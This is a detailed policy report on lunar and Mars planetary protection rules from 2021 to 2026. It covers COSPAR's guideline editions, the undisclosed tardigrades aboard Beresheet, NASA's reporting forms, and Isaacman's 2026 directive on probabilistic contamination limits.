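COSPAR also said in 2021 that there was a strong need for scientists and others to discuss research reserves on the Moon, similar to those in Antarctica. It created none then, and the lunar guidelines in its two later editions contain none. *A mining code for regulating lunar water ice mining activities* proposes a version of the idea called Lunar Preservation Areas, where nobody could mine ice, modeled on the areas of the ocean floor that the International Seabed Authority closes to mining.

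A reserve would protect ice from excavation, which an inventory cannot do. But it would not keep out gas from landings elsewhere, so researchers would still need exhaust records. Governments would also have to agree to a legal ban on mining, since COSPAR has no power to impose one.

More recently, the European Science Foundation assembled a working group, at the European Space Agency's request, to review the lunar rules. Anand, Batty and colleagues (2025) report in *Scientific context for reviewing planetary protection protocols for lunar exploration* that operators' declarations can be used to estimate how much organic material missions carry. Researchers cannot yet tell whether that amount would spoil studies of the chemistry that preceded life, or how long exhaust, outgassed material and human waste remain on the surface or in the exosphere.

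The group provisionally recommended laboratory experiments, simulations checked against real data where possible, and more discussion between scientists and companies about how to reduce specific contaminants. It also suggested the Antarctic agreements as an example for protecting the shadowed regions. By then, COSPAR had been collecting inventories under its new categories for four years, but no one could say how much contamination was too much.

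### The 2024 and 2026 editions

In December 2023 the panel's leaders told its members that pressure on COSPAR to relax its guidelines "has not stopped in the past few years". They cited a recent example, the Commercial Space Act, which was then before the US Congress. The bill would have required the federal government to interpret the Outer Space Treaty in a way that minimized regulation of American companies, and barred it from treating COSPAR's guidelines as international obligations of the United States.

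The following March, COSPAR adopted a reorganized policy, which a subcommittee of the panel had been drafting since 2023. According to NASA's *Restructured COSPAR Planetary Protection Policy Recently Released* (2024), this was the first restructuring in the policy's history. COSPAR (2024) kept Categories II, IIa and IIb, with the same latitude limits and inventories.

COSPAR softened the language, replacing "requirements" with "guidelines" and saying that a lunar mission "should" file its inventory, where the 2021 text had "shall". In an accompanying editorial, it explained that it called the policy voluntary and non-binding so that nobody would describe it as mandatory for meeting Article IX. It also wanted to "limit the perception of COSPAR as a regulator". Under the new text, a mission team should make its case to the government that authorizes the flight. COSPAR still recommends that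 teams share information with its panel, but no longer wants to be responsible for confidential details.

These changes removed no legal duty, because COSPAR never had the power to create one. They may have made the standard easier to defend against politicians who objected to foreign regulation, but a government that wants to excuse its companies can now cite COSPAR's own words. The changes are consistent with the pressure the panel's leaders had described, but COSPAR said its aim was clarity, and the timing alone doesn't prove that the bill influenced the text.

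The 2024 edition was not entirely clear about what lunar missions had to report. COSPAR's summary table indicated that only Category IIb missions needed an organic inventory, but the guidelines also called for a list of engine products from Category IIa missions. The panel's leaders had made the same simplification in their 2023 slides and repeated it in 2024. A Category IIa team that consulted only the table could have concluded that it did not need to report its engine products. COSPAR corrected the table in its next edition.

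That edition, which the Bureau approved in November 2025 and COSPAR published in January 2026, again kept the three lunar categories. COSPAR listed crewed missions under them by name and expanded both inventories. Category IIa missions should now report volatile organic material, leftover propellant and combustion products from the propulsion system, the thrusters that control a spacecraft's orientation, and other systems. Water is a combustion product, so teams should report it on a natural reading, but a reluctant team could argue otherwise because the passage still appears under the heading "Organic Inventory". Category IIb missions should include secondary payloads in their inventories and consider what a plausible failure might leave on the Moon.

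The main change in the 2026 edition was stricter rules for icy worlds elsewhere in the solar system. COSPAR had previously applied its stricter treatment only to Jupiter's moon Europa and Saturn's moon Enceladus, and had placed other icy bodies, such as Ganymede and Titan, in Category II if an analysis supported it. After studying newer findings about hidden oceans, COSPAR made Category III the default for flybys and orbiters at every icy world, and Category IV the default for landers. A mission can still qualify for Category II if its team shows a less than one in 10,000 chance that any part of the spacecraft will reach an environment warmer than −28°C within 1,000 years. COSPAR considers Earth organisms unable to multiply below that temperature. It exempted missions already on their way or in advanced development from the change.

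## What lunar missions declare, from Beresheet to Artemis

COSPAR's rules for the Moon call for a record of what a spacecraft leaves there but do not limit it. They therefore depend on mission teams knowing what their spacecraft carry and reporting it honestly. In April 2019, twelve days before NASA announced its review board, the private Israeli lander Beresheet crashed on the Moon with cargo that its operators did not know about.

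### The tardigrades on Beresheet

Israel Aerospace Industries built Beresheet for SpaceIL, the private organization that planned and ran the mission. The lander carried the Lunar Library, an archive about the size of a DVD, for the non-profit Arch Mission Foundation. The library contained human DNA and dried tardigrades, animals less than a millimetre long that can survive for years without water in suspended animation. The foundation had set some of the tardigrades in artificial amber and stuck others to tape, according to The New Daily (2019).

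Nova Spivack, the foundation's head, had planned to send DNA and tardigrades on later missions. A few weeks before he was due to deliver the library, he and another engineer decided to add them to this one, according to TechSpot's *Failed Israeli lunar lander Beresheet had a secret biological payload*. Mission officials had approved the library but did not know about the addition. "We didn't tell them we were putting life in this thing," Spivack said after Wired broke the story in August 2019. He explained that space agencies dislike last-minute changes. The Space Review adds that he told neither SpaceIL nor Israel Aerospace Industries.

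Beresheet launched from Florida, so the FAA had to review the payload. According to Ground Based Space Matters' *No Tardigrades Here*, the agency's regulation at the time called for the payload's name and class, size and weight, owner and operator, orbits, any hazardous or radioactive materials, intended operations, and the point at which the launch company would give up control of it. The list doesn't mention living or biological material. SpaceIL declared its hazardous materials and its plan to land, send back pictures and video, and measure magnetism, according to SpaceWatch.Global. That declaration could have been accurate without informing the FAA about the tardigrades.

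Officials could have considered the tardigrades that the Arch Mission Foundation put aboard Beresheet during the FAA's payload review. The FAA looks at planetary protection in these reviews, and NASA helps it evaluate missions that NASA doesn't run. Even with hindsight, the National Academies could not tell which legal requirement the foundation had broken.

COSPAR's 2019 policy would not have revealed the tardigrades aboard Beresheet, because it called for an inventory of organic materials above 1 kilogram and they weighed far less. NASA's current rules require even less. *Implementing Planetary Protection Requirements for Space Flight*, NASA's 2022 technical standard, requires teams to list organisms they carry on purpose only for Categories III and IV, which don't include the Moon. The National Academies wanted an exception for such organisms in 2020, but a NASA team could now land tardigrades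 on a lunar plain without mentioning them in its planetary protection reports.

Spivack told the Canadian broadcaster CBC that the tardigrades were "most definitely still alive". Later experiments make this doubtful. Traspas and Burchell (2021), in *Tardigrade Survival Limits in High-Speed Impacts*, froze tardigrades and fired them from a gas gun into sand. Some recovered after impacts at up to about 0.9 kilometres per second, which produced a shock pressure of 1.14 gigapascals, but none survived faster ones. The experiments don't settle the matter, because nobody measured the pressure inside the library when Beresheet crashed, and dried animals in resin may respond differently from frozen ones. Any survivors would remain dormant without liquid water.

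A rule that depends on disclosure can fail when the person who signs the declaration does not know everything aboard, as happened when SpaceIL answered for a payload whose owner had kept something back. Spivack also expected a late declaration to cause trouble, so it was easier for him to say nothing. Officials can reduce both problems by asking every payload owner directly and by making late changes easy to report. NASA now does some of this. It advises teams to include secondary payloads in their inventories, and it has them report changes after launch if they have already submitted the pre-launch report. These measures help people who are careless or in a hurry, but someone determined to hide a few specks of dried tissue could still do so.

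### From a category to a final report

On a NASA mission, the project manager consults the planetary protection officer while engineers are still working out the basic design. NASA settles the mission's category by the time it reviews the system's requirements. The team then files a series of documents, and for a lunar mission the officer has to agree to each one. If another agency or a company leads the mission, that partner is responsible for showing that the mission complies.

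The table combines NASA's procedures with its technical standard. Category IIb covers landings near the poles and in permanently shadowed regions, and Category IIa covers all other landings.

| Stage | Category IIa | Category IIb |
|---|---|---|
| Early design | Proposed category, landing site, other bodies on the route, outline of the hardware, secondary payloads with their own propulsion, and what will happen to the spacecraft at the end | The same |
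| Implementation plan | A short plan naming the places where the spacecraft will or might hit the surface | The same, with an assessment of organic materials aboard |
| Before launch | Volatile organic materials, leftover propellant and combustion products that the spacecraft may release | The same, and an inventory of organic materials aboard in amounts above 1 kilogram |
| After launch | The actual trajectory compared with the planned one, and any changes to earlier reports | The same |
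| End of mission | Volatile organic materials, leftover propellant and combustion products that the spacecraft released or that remain aboard | The same |

The list of gases and propellants that COSPAR adopted for Category IIa in 2021 covered only organic products from the propulsion system. By August 2022, NASA had a broader list that included combustion products and leftover propellant, and COSPAR put nearly the same list in its 2026 edition. NASA's definition of organic material excludes carbon monoxide, carbon dioxide and cyanides, but a team that reports all its combustion products should still include the two oxides, along with water.

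The standard exempts lunar missions from many other requirements. Their builders don't have to work in a controlled manufacturing environment, which NASA requires for other Category II missions. NASA's summary table shows that a Category IIb team doesn't have to assess biological materials in its plan, though one passage could suggest otherwise.

Lunar teams don't have to preserve samples of their materials either. NASA requires Category III and IV missions to archive 50 grams of any organic material that the spacecraft carries in amounts above 25 kilograms. A researcher who later finds an unexpected compound can compare it with the actual plastic or glue, which is much better evidence than a trade name in a spreadsheet. *Organic Inventory* (Hoey, Soares and colleagues, 2026), a presentation on contamination from lunar landers, lists the missions with samples in the archive, which run from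 Viking to Perseverance and include no lunar missions.

### The reporting forms of May 2025

On 29 May 2025 NASA's planetary protection office announced two standard forms for lunar missions. The first, for the organic inventory, has sections for each material's name, use and amount. The second, for the post-launch and end-of-mission reports, has yes-or-no questions with space for details. The forms give missions with many small payloads a common format, which Lisa Pratt had tried to provide with a one-page form in 2019.

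Before releasing the two forms, NASA revised the inventory form and shortened the one for later reports in response to comments from commercial providers, according to its *New Lunar Reporting Forms Now Available to Fulfill Reporting Requirements* (2025). Providers fill in the forms, so they are well placed to notice confusing questions, and a short form completed properly is more useful than a long one left half empty. But NASA doesn't mention asking the lunar chemists who might use the answers.

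The form for later reports is also weak. The end-of-mission report is the only place where a team can record what its spacecraft actually released, because the pre-launch report contains only forecasts. A yes-or-no answer can show that a lander vented its leftover propellant, but a researcher will also want to know how much it vented and when. The report will include those figures only if the team adds them in the space for further details.

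NASA wrote the forms for its own missions and for those it flies with partners. Benardini, the planetary protection officer, said they might also suit commercial missions that use a voluntary payload review. A company that flies to the Moon without NASA may therefore use the forms, but NASA cannot require it to.

### Who keeps the reports

In their March 2026 briefing to the National Academies' planetary protection committee, Benardini and colleagues said that NASA archives the reports and marks any restrictions on their release. Some contain a company's proprietary information, and others may fall under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which limit the sharing of American space technology with foreigners. COSPAR's panel could help countries coordinate their reports "as needed". The officials did not name the archive or explain how outside researchers could access it.

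This omission is serious because NASA keeps the reports for future scientists, many of whom will not work for NASA or live in the United States. COSPAR does not make up for it, since it has said it does not want to be responsible for confidential details. A chemist in Europe who found methane in polar ice in 2045 might need figures from American, Chinese and Indian landers, and would have to ask each country for them.

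Anand and colleagues, the European group that reviewed the lunar rules, accept that companies need to protect proprietary information. Agencies could avoid much of the conflict between secrecy and research by releasing chemical names and rough masses while keeping component designs private, since researchers studying ice have little use for engine drawings.

### Two commercial landers and Artemis II

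Blue Ghost Mission 1, a robotic lander that Firefly Aerospace flew for NASA, landed in March 2025 on a plain at about 18°N, a location that put it in Category IIa. Hoey and colleagues estimate that the lander weighed 469 kilograms without propellant and launched with about 1,000 kilograms of it. The fuel was monomethylhydrazine, an organic compound, and the oxidizer was a mixture of nitrogen oxides.

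These figures give an idea of what a Category IIa report contains. If Blue Ghost's engines matched the National Academies' figures for this kind of propellant, burning the whole tonne would produce about 420 kilograms of nitrogen, 300 of carbon dioxide, 210 of water and 0.6 of methane, with traces of other organic compounds. The lander would release much of this on the way to the Moon.

Leftover fuel could matter more than any organic compound in the exhaust. If only 1% of the propellant remained at touchdown and half of that was fuel, the lander would hold about 5 kilograms of monomethylhydrazine, roughly eight times the mass of methane produced by burning the entire load. For this reason, Hoey and colleagues treat vented, unspent propellant as a separate source of contamination. The amount of leftover fuel cannot be estimated precisely before launch, so an accurate end-of-mission report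 is especially useful.

Intuitive Machines landed Odysseus near the south pole in February 2024. The lander was in Category IIb, so its team had to submit a full inventory of materials as well as a report on gases. Both landers flew before NASA issued its standard forms.

Hoey and colleagues took all their figures for Blue Ghost from public information, even though NASA had paid for the flight and its planetary protection office had directed their research. They may still have been able to see the mission's filings, since a public presentation would need public figures anyway. For the two crewed landers that NASA has ordered, Blue Origin's Blue Moon and SpaceX's Starship, they listed every mass and thrust as "TBD" (to be determined).

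Artemis II needed much less paperwork than either robotic lander because it took a crew around the Moon without landing, and NASA requires no organic inventory or exhaust report for lunar flybys and orbiters. Benardini, Lalime and colleagues (2026) told COSPAR's panel in January, in *NASA Office of Planetary Protection Update and Status*, that the office's work included a pre-launch report for Artemis II and planning for Artemis III's category and reports. By March the office was extending NASA's 2021 procedures for robotic missions to crewed flights, with only minor technical changes.

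Crewed landings will be harder to document. A robotic lander releases most of its gas in short bursts, when its engines fire or its tanks vent, but a crewed vehicle also releases gas from its cabin, airlock and life-support system for as long as people live in it. Experience in Earth orbit suggests that these releases can be substantial. Venting from the Russian space station Mir left organic films more than a micrometre thick, the worst such contamination on record. On the International Space Station, amines from a system that removes carbon dioxide darkened the area around its vent. A crew on the Moon could filter some of these gases or choose when to release them, but Hoey and colleagues expect this would only reduce the contamination, not eliminate it.

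### What the 2024 workshop found missing

On 27 and 28 February 2024, NASA held a workshop in Washington on whether its organic inventories and archives met scientists' needs. Benardini and colleagues told the National Academies that about 60 people attended from NASA headquarters, seven NASA centres and industry. They mentioned no one from universities or foreign agencies, although the NASA centres employ scientists.

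Hoey and two of his co-authors, Carlos Soares and John Alred, spoke at the workshop about exhaust, venting and the gases that materials release in a vacuum. In their June 2026 presentation, they list the faults they see in the inventories. Teams normally work from a materials list that engineers keep for other purposes. The templates often lack proper fields for a material's mass, volume or location on the spacecraft, and teams leave many of the other fields blank. A threshold based on mass can also miss an important source, because a small amount of glue that readily gives off gas may contaminate more than a large block of stable plastic.

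They also complain that the inventory ignores exhaust, venting and leaks, but this criticism applies less to the current rules. The slide cites a NASA document that the agency cancelled in 2021, and the standard that followed in 2022 covers combustion products and leftover propellant. Rewriting the standard does not, however, ensure that anyone fills in the blank entries.

The group suggests using a template from Europa Clipper, NASA's mission to Jupiter's moon Europa. NASA would require teams to fill in each material's mass, volume, location and surface area exposed to vacuum. The group also suggests analysing and keeping the residue from a test that many spacecraft already undergo. Before launch, engineers heat the spacecraft in a vacuum chamber, and some of the gas it gives off condenses on cold surfaces. This residue would give researchers a chemical sample of what the assembled spacecraft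 releases.

At the workshop, Hoey and colleagues also proposed a simpler guide, called a "T-shirt" chart because it sorts landers by size. It would have four sizes, from small robotic landers to Starship, and four sources of contamination: materials, exhaust, venting and leaks. For each combination of size and source, it would give a typical composition and the distance over which contamination exceeds a chosen level. Researchers could then make a reasonable estimate of the contamination from a lander with a poor inventory. The version they showed in June 2026, more than two years later, had the headings but no results.

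NASA was still reviewing their proposed method for assessing landing sites that month. They also asked for a joint working group with the European and Japanese space agencies to study organic inventories and share data from vacuum tests.

### The case for simpler reports

At the March 2026 briefing, Benardini and colleagues described a modest system with no limit on the type or quantity of organic material that a mission may take to the Moon. They considered the period of biological exploration there to be over, so neither crews nor biological payloads were a concern for planetary protection. Missions still had to estimate their organic material before launch and update the estimate at the end, based on a model and the plan for disposing of the spacecraft. The reports were a first step toward a reference for future scientists, and rough figures were enough.

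The officials also said that the pace and complexity of lunar exploration were "starting to call into question the value and intent of reporting". NASA hopes for ten commercial landings a year from 2027, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA seeks lunar payload concepts for expanded CLPS missions*. Some landers will carry payloads from many owners. A crewed programme will add cargo deliveries, rovers, spacesuits and packed supplies, and someone will have to combine the records for all of them.

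The officials also made a practical argument, that "we already have that data". Mission teams keep materials lists, cargo manifests and packing lists, and they analyse contamination to protect their own instruments. Copying all this into another report takes time and may add nothing. The officials suggested that a programme could report its organic materials in full for the first mission and only the changes after that, which seems sensible for a company that lands the same vehicle several times a year.

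It is also hard to identify a decision that the reports have changed. Since there are no limits, no report can show that a mission carried too much. European officials have had similar doubts. The ESA (2024) update to COSPAR described a study to determine how useful an organic list is, and included the question "What to do with it?" ESA has kept the lists in the meantime, and the ESA (2026) planetary protection handbook, published in July, includes one template for bulk materials and another for propulsion and life-support equipment.

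### The case for a baseline

If the data already exist, that is a better reason to simplify the forms than to drop the reports, since sending a copy to an archive takes a team little effort. Leaving the only copy with a company is risky, because the company may close, change owners or delete old files long before anyone needs them. The blank entries that Hoey and colleagues found also suggest that some of the information does not exist in a usable form.

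Nobody has yet used the reports to settle a scientific question, which is unsurprising. NASA is keeping them for researchers who will sample the polar ice in the future, and the record-keeping has to start before the contamination it is meant to identify. The European Science Foundation's *New ESF Study for ESA Identifies Measures to Protect the Moon's Most Pristine Environments* warns that activity at the poles could compromise a record billions of years old before anyone understands it. Companies that hope to mine the ice also have reason to want good records because, as Benardini and colleagues note, organic contamination could leave impurities in water and fuel made on the Moon.

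A future researcher could recover some of this information even if missions filed nothing. More than fifty years after Apollo 17, Hoey and colleagues could still find public figures for its lander's engines, dry mass and propellant (about 8,200 kilograms for the descent and 2,400 for the ascent). A spacecraft's basic specifications tend to survive in press kits and technical papers. Details that vary between flights are much easier to lose, such as how much fuel was left at touchdown, when a crew vented its cabin, or a change of adhesive between two otherwise identical landers. The isotopes in a particular batch of propellant would be almost impossible to recover, and neither NASA's standard nor its description of the forms mentions them.

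NASA could therefore reasonably simplify its reporting requirements by dropping information that researchers will easily find elsewhere and asking for better figures on what each flight released. At the briefing, however, its officials said that "simple volatile reporting of what's in the tanks" was enough. The contents of the tanks are among the easiest facts to reconstruct later, and they don't show how much propellant burned, where it burned or how much escaped unburned.

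Reporting only the differences between missions could work well if the first report is complete. If it has blank fields, every later report that refers to it will have the same gaps. It would make sense for NASA to check the first inventory of each new lander thoroughly before accepting a page of changes and measured releases for each later flight.

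## NASA's September 2026 directive on all planetary protection rules

Six months after NASA's planetary protection officials questioned the value of lunar reports, the agency's Administrator, Jared Isaacman, ordered a review of all its planetary protection rules. Keith Cowing published the full text on 29 September in *Planetary Protection Directive From NASA Administrator Isaacman* (2026). The directive is about a page long and mostly concerns Mars. Isaacman doesn't mention the Moon, but he wants the review to cover "all solar system bodies that NASA explores", and the Moon is one of them.

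### What Isaacman ordered

Isaacman changed one rule before the wider review. NASA will "immediately initiate a return" to allowing each mission at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing a world of interest to Earth life that could survive and multiply there. This limit is the baseline while NASA's planetary protection officer, Nick Benardini, leads the review. He must deliver recommendations by December 2026.

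Isaacman wants to replace "procedure-heavy, prescriptive bioburden rules", which limit the number of microbes aboard a spacecraft, with models that estimate how microbes leave the spacecraft, where they travel, whether they survive, and how likely the spacecraft is to fail. He told Benardini to engage with partners such as COSPAR "as appropriate", while "preserving NASA's aims". NASA could therefore depart from COSPAR's policy, as it did for the Moon in July 2020.

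Isaacman argues that the new approach would reflect decades of research and let NASA explore faster, but he gives no figure for the time or money that the present rules require. The European Space Agency estimates that planetary protection accounts for up to about 5% of the cost of landing the Rosalind Franklin rover on Mars, and less than 1% for the Trace Gas Orbiter, according to Avi Blizovsky (2026) on the Israeli science site Hayadan. These are modest shares for robotic missions. Cost is a secondary problem for crewed missions, because nobody can clean an astronaut as thoroughly as a robot.

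### The history of the 1-in-10,000 limit

Isaacman writes that COSPAR chose the limit in the 1960s simply because of what dry-heat sterilization could then achieve. The number does date to a 1964 COSPAR resolution, but there it was the maximum permitted chance that a lander carried even one living organism. Such a figure could plausibly have come from heat treatment, because baking a spacecraft affects whether anything aboard survives. For the same number, a limit on living organisms aboard is much stricter than the limit Isaacman describes, because most microbes that reached Mars would die without multiplying.

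Isaacman is right that the probabilistic approach is old. By the end of the 1960s COSPAR was also setting limits on the chance of contaminating a planet, and Benardini and colleagues count the contamination analyses for NASA's Viking landers of the 1970s among the tools the agency already has. The approach never disappeared, and COSPAR's 2026 rule for icy worlds uses the same limit of 1 in 10,000. Benardini, Lalime and Spry (2025) point out in *NASA Office of Planetary Protection Update* that NASA's 2022 technical standard already accepts "prescriptive or performance based" methods. Isaacman is turning an optional method into the usual one.

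Isaacman's account is less reliable on the "period of biological exploration," the time when strict controls apply so that scientists can look for native life before Earth organisms confuse the search. He writes that COSPAR extended the period to 50 years from launch, and then that "the original 50-year" period is coming to a close. But an extended period must originally have been shorter, and COSPAR's estimate in 1969 was 20 years. The period is coming to a close if the 50 years began with the Viking launches in 1975. If it runs from each mission's own launch, however, a lander that leaves in 2028 must account for contamination until 2078. The expiry of an old deadline is therefore a weak reason for changing the rules.

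COSPAR has both tightened and relaxed its rules for Mars, although Isaacman describes a steady move toward more conservative measures. COSPAR added stricter rules for "special regions", places on Mars where Earth organisms might be able to multiply, but relaxed the rules for other landers. NASA baked each Viking lander whole, whereas most landers since have only had to meet a spore limit.

### A limit on spores and a limit on probability

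A Mars lander that stays out of special regions and doesn't look for life may currently carry up to 300,000 bacterial spores on its surfaces. Under a probability limit, the number aboard is only the first term in a calculation:

*spores aboard × share that escape × share that reach a habitable place × share that survive × share that multiply*

When the result is much smaller than one, it approximates the chance that at least one organism will establish itself. The table applies the formula to two imaginary landers, both subject to the 300,000-spore limit. All the figures are invented for illustration.

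| Step | Lander A, near possible ice | Lander B, on a dry plain |
|---|---|---|
| Spores aboard | 200,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Escape from the lander | 1 in 1,000, leaving 200 | 1 in 1,000, leaving 3,000 |
| Reach a habitable place | 1 in 100, leaving 2 | 1 in 100,000, leaving 0.03 |
| Survive the journey | 1 in 1,000, leaving 0.002 | 1 in 1,000, leaving 0.00003 |
| Multiply on arrival | 1 in 10, leaving 0.0002 | 1 in 10, leaving 0.000003 |
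| Chance of contamination | 2 in 10,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 |
| Limit of 300,000 spores | Passes | Fails |
| Limit of 1 in 10,000 | Fails | Passes |

Lander B is fifteen times dirtier than Lander A but much less likely to contaminate Mars. The best argument for a probability limit is that it accounts for conditions around each landing site, while the 300,000-spore limit is the same everywhere outside the special regions.

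The approach's weakness is that most of its numbers are hard to check. Engineers can swab a lander before launch and count the spores, but they can't observe whether a spore survives being blown across Mars. If the team for Lander A decided that only 1 spore in 1,000 would reach the ice, instead of 1 in 100, their estimate would fall to 2 in 100,000 and the lander would pass without anyone cleaning it. If dust shielded the spores from Lander B, and 1 in 10 survived the journey instead of 1 in 1,000, the estimate would rise to 3 in 10,000 and the lander would fail.

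The possibility of a crash also changes the result. Suppose Lander B has a 5% chance of crashing, and a crash would scatter half its spores. The chance of contamination rises to about 8 in 100,000, just inside the limit. A team that ignored crashes would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 25, so Isaacman is right to include the spacecraft's reliability among the inputs.

Blizovsky mainly cautions that a model is only as good as its assumptions and the way people test them. The planetary protection officer can currently check a team's spore counts by taking independent samples. The officer would need an equivalent check for models, such as a second group that runs the calculation with its own figures, or a standard set of values that teams may change only with evidence.

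A limit per mission also does not cap the total risk. A hundred missions that each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of contaminating Mars would together have about a 1% chance of doing so. In 1969 COSPAR dealt with this by setting a combined limit of 1 in 1,000 for all countries' missions during the period of exploration. Isaacman's directive sets no combined limit, although he expects more traffic to Mars.

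### Whether NASA would tighten or loosen the limit

Isaacman writes that NASA's objective is "to further reduce this threshold". Read literally, this would make the rule stricter. If the permitted chance of contamination fell from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, for example, a mission that only just met the baseline would fail.

That reading is surprising because elsewhere in the directive Isaacman complains that earlier policies became too conservative, and he wants NASA to move faster. He may have meant that NASA would reduce the burden of the requirement, in which case the permitted probability could rise. He may also have meant what he wrote. Missions on dry ground might easily meet a much lower limit once better models replaced cautious assumptions, so NASA could tighten the limit while loosening its practices.

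The basis for the change is also unusual. The new figure is to depend on current science, reliability data and "NASA's goals". The first two can show how likely contamination is, while NASA's goals bear on how much risk the agency is willing to accept. It would help if the recommendations kept the estimate of likelihood separate from the decision about risk.

### Missions that look for life

Missions "actively searching for evidence of life in target regions" will keep their existing requirements, to the extent that their investigations need them. This protects life-detection experiments from contamination by their own spacecraft, such as bacteria on a drill, which would make their results worthless.

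It doesn't protect that experiment from other spacecraft. Under the probability limit, a lander without life-detection instruments could arrive first, carrying millions of spores, and leave some of them on ground that a later mission would sample. This problem may be small. *Dispersal of Bacterial Spores Away From Spacecraft on the Martian Surface* (Cowing, 2026) describes a paper concluding that spores dispersing from a lander are unlikely to contaminate later life-detection samples. If other researchers confirm this result, it would be a good reason to accept dirtier landers in some places.

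Another gap is that Isaacman's limit applies only to organisms that could survive and multiply. In December 2025, Benardini and colleagues gave a broader list of what NASA wants to control. It included organisms that don't replicate, cell debris, and organic compounds, all of which can produce a false positive. The officials excluded litter and general environmental protection. A mission could satisfy Isaacman's limit and still leave behind plenty of material from the broader list.

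### The team that will supply the numbers

A month earlier, in late August, NASA had invited outside experts to join a temporary group called M-FORCE (Cowing, 2026, *NASA Establishes Mars Forward Operational Risk and Contamination Evaluation (M-FORCE) Tiger Team*). It asked the group to use more than 60 years of data about Mars's atmosphere and surface to update the estimated chances that microbes escape, survive and grow there. It also asked whether cleaning methods that date from Viking still work well. The work covers orbiters and Category IVa landers, which don't carry instruments to search for living organisms.

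*M-FORCE Tiger Team Meets To Modernize Planetary Protection* (Cowing, 2026) lists eight outside members of the group. They include Trista Vick-Majors of Michigan Technological University, Mathieu Lapôtre, a planetary scientist at Stanford, and David Fidler, a law professor at Indiana University. None of the eight works for a company that launches or lands spacecraft, whereas four of the eleven members of NASA's 2019 review board came from industry. NASA still has a lot of influence over the group, because eight NASA employees form its steering committee, and Benardini and other headquarters officials support the group.

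The members met in Cleveland in October. NASA said they would send findings to Isaacman "in the coming weeks" and it would release the final version "once approved". The agency wants the findings to keep the rules scientifically defensible, but also "aligned with the agency's ambitions for accelerated exploration". That second aim should not affect an estimate of whether a spore survives on Mars, and readers will need to see the group's reasoning to judge whether it did.

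The timing is also awkward, because Isaacman brought back the probability limit in September, before M-FORCE had reported. In March 2026 Benardini and colleagues had told the National Academies that "probabilistic tools need to be developed" for Mars, including an updated mathematical model and new biological data. Until teams have an agreed model, it is hard to see how they could show that they meet the limit. Isaacman doesn't explain whether the spore limits still apply in the meantime.

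### COSPAR's proposal for Mars

COSPAR's planetary protection panel endorsed a similar change for Mars on the day Isaacman's directive became public. COSPAR's statement, in *COSPAR Panel On Planetary Protection Endorses Proposed Update* (Cowing, 2026), describes a probabilistic option alongside the current spore limits. A team that chose this option would model its own mission and show that the chance of contamination was no more than 1 in 10,000 over the 50-year period of biological exploration.

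The panel had consulted for a year and discussed the idea at COSPAR's 2026 assembly in Florence, so it wasn't reacting to Isaacman's announcement. NASA has a seat on the panel and had been arguing for such an approach since at least December 2025, so it may have influenced the panel before the announcement. The proposal still needed approval from COSPAR's Bureau.

COSPAR and NASA would use the same number, but COSPAR would let teams choose between two tests. In the example above, Lander A would fail the probability limit but pass the spore limit, and Lander B would do the opposite. Each team could choose the test its lander passes, so both landers would fly. The rule would be only as strict as the easier test for each mission. COSPAR could avoid this by requiring the probabilistic method near possible ice, where a spore count is least informative.

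### Why NASA wanted a change in 2026

The technical argument for new rules predates Isaacman's time at NASA. On 9 December 2025, Benardini and colleagues told the National Academies that the existing requirements were not sufficient for crewed missions, missions that use local resources, or robotic spacecraft with more than 1,500 square metres of surface. Part of the difficulty is that the usual spore limit allows an average of 300 per square metre but no more than 300,000 in total. A spacecraft with 1,500 square metres of surface reaches that total at 200 per square metre, so a very large spacecraft has to be cleaner per square metre than a small one.

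The limit is much harder to meet with people aboard, because a human body carries tens of trillions of bacteria. If 30 trillion microbes faced the same odds as Lander B's spores, about 30 would establish themselves on Mars. The odds would have to be 300,000 times lower to meet the limit. A sealed cabin would help, and most human bacteria are far more fragile than spores, but planners of a crewed mission will have a strong incentive to choose favourable assumptions.

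Political pressure increased later that month. President Trump issued an executive order, *Ensuring American Space Superiority*, whose goals Benardini and colleagues summarized for COSPAR's panel in January 2026. They include:

- returning Americans to the Moon by 2028 and preparing for the journey to Mars;
- building the first parts of a permanent lunar outpost by 2030;
- attracting at least $50 billion of additional investment to American space markets by 2028;
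- increasing the number of launches and re-entries, partly through "policy reforms".

The summary includes nothing about contamination, and Isaacman doesn't cite the order in his planetary protection directive. He had issued an earlier directive, on NASA's workforce, expressly to fulfil the order, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Isaacman Wants to Restore NASA's Core Competencies*. The order is probably partly why, in September, he gave Benardini only about three months to review the rules for the whole solar system. It can't explain why the directive takes a probabilistic approach, because NASA's officials had already recommended one.

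### What applies since the 2021 rules expired

NASA's main planetary protection document, NPR 8715.24, was due to expire on 24 September 2026, five days before the directive appeared. In March, officials expected a draft that would apply it to crewed missions to be ready for internal review in four to six months. By mid-November, NASA had not publicly confirmed whether it had extended or replaced the document.

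The old rules probably still apply. The previous version of the same document was due to expire in April 2016, but NASA did not formally cancel it until September 2021. Isaacman's phrase "existing requirements" would make little sense if those requirements had lapsed the week before. NASA's technical standard, which contains most of the detailed duties, has no expiry date in the agency's list of current documents. Contracts that already include the rules would bind companies even if the rules have expired.

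The rules for crewed missions are less certain. In December 2025, Benardini and colleagues listed NASA's interim directive on human missions to Mars as cancelled. The 2021 document covers only robotic missions, so the technical standard is the main remaining document for crewed missions.

The treaty duty to avoid harmful contamination remains, but *NASA Planetary Protection Handbook* (Cowing, 2026) explains in its introduction that the treaty doesn't define "harmful contamination" and that the interpretation of the term changes with technology and science. NASA presents this flexibility as one reason the treaty has lasted. It also lets Isaacman change what NASA counts as harmful without contradicting any definition in the treaty.

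### The Moon and the December recommendations

Isaacman's limit would be almost meaningless on the Moon. Earth organisms can't multiply there, so every lunar lander would meet the limit without cleaning anything or filing any report. The limit also doesn't cover chemical contamination of the polar ice. If NASA adopted a single probabilistic test for every world, the organic inventory and the exhaust record would serve no purpose under its rules.

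Benardini's team could improve on this by recommending that NASA ask each mission to estimate the mass of water and organic compounds it would add to the polar ice. Contamination models suit the Moon well because researchers have already simulated how exhaust travels to the cold traps, and engine gases are much easier to measure than spore survival. Before NASA could turn these estimates into a limit, scientists would have to decide how much contamination is too much, which they have not done. M-FORCE can't settle this because it works only on Mars, and NASA's announcements don't mention a similar group for the Moon.

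By mid-November 2026 NASA had not published M-FORCE's findings, the recommendations due in December, or any draft showing what it intended for the Moon. No company or scientific society appeared to have published a detailed response to the directive, and COSPAR's 30 September statement on its Mars proposal did not discuss the directive. NASA has promised to release M-FORCE's final report, but the directive does not commit the agency to publishing Benardini's recommendations or to inviting comments before it acts on them.

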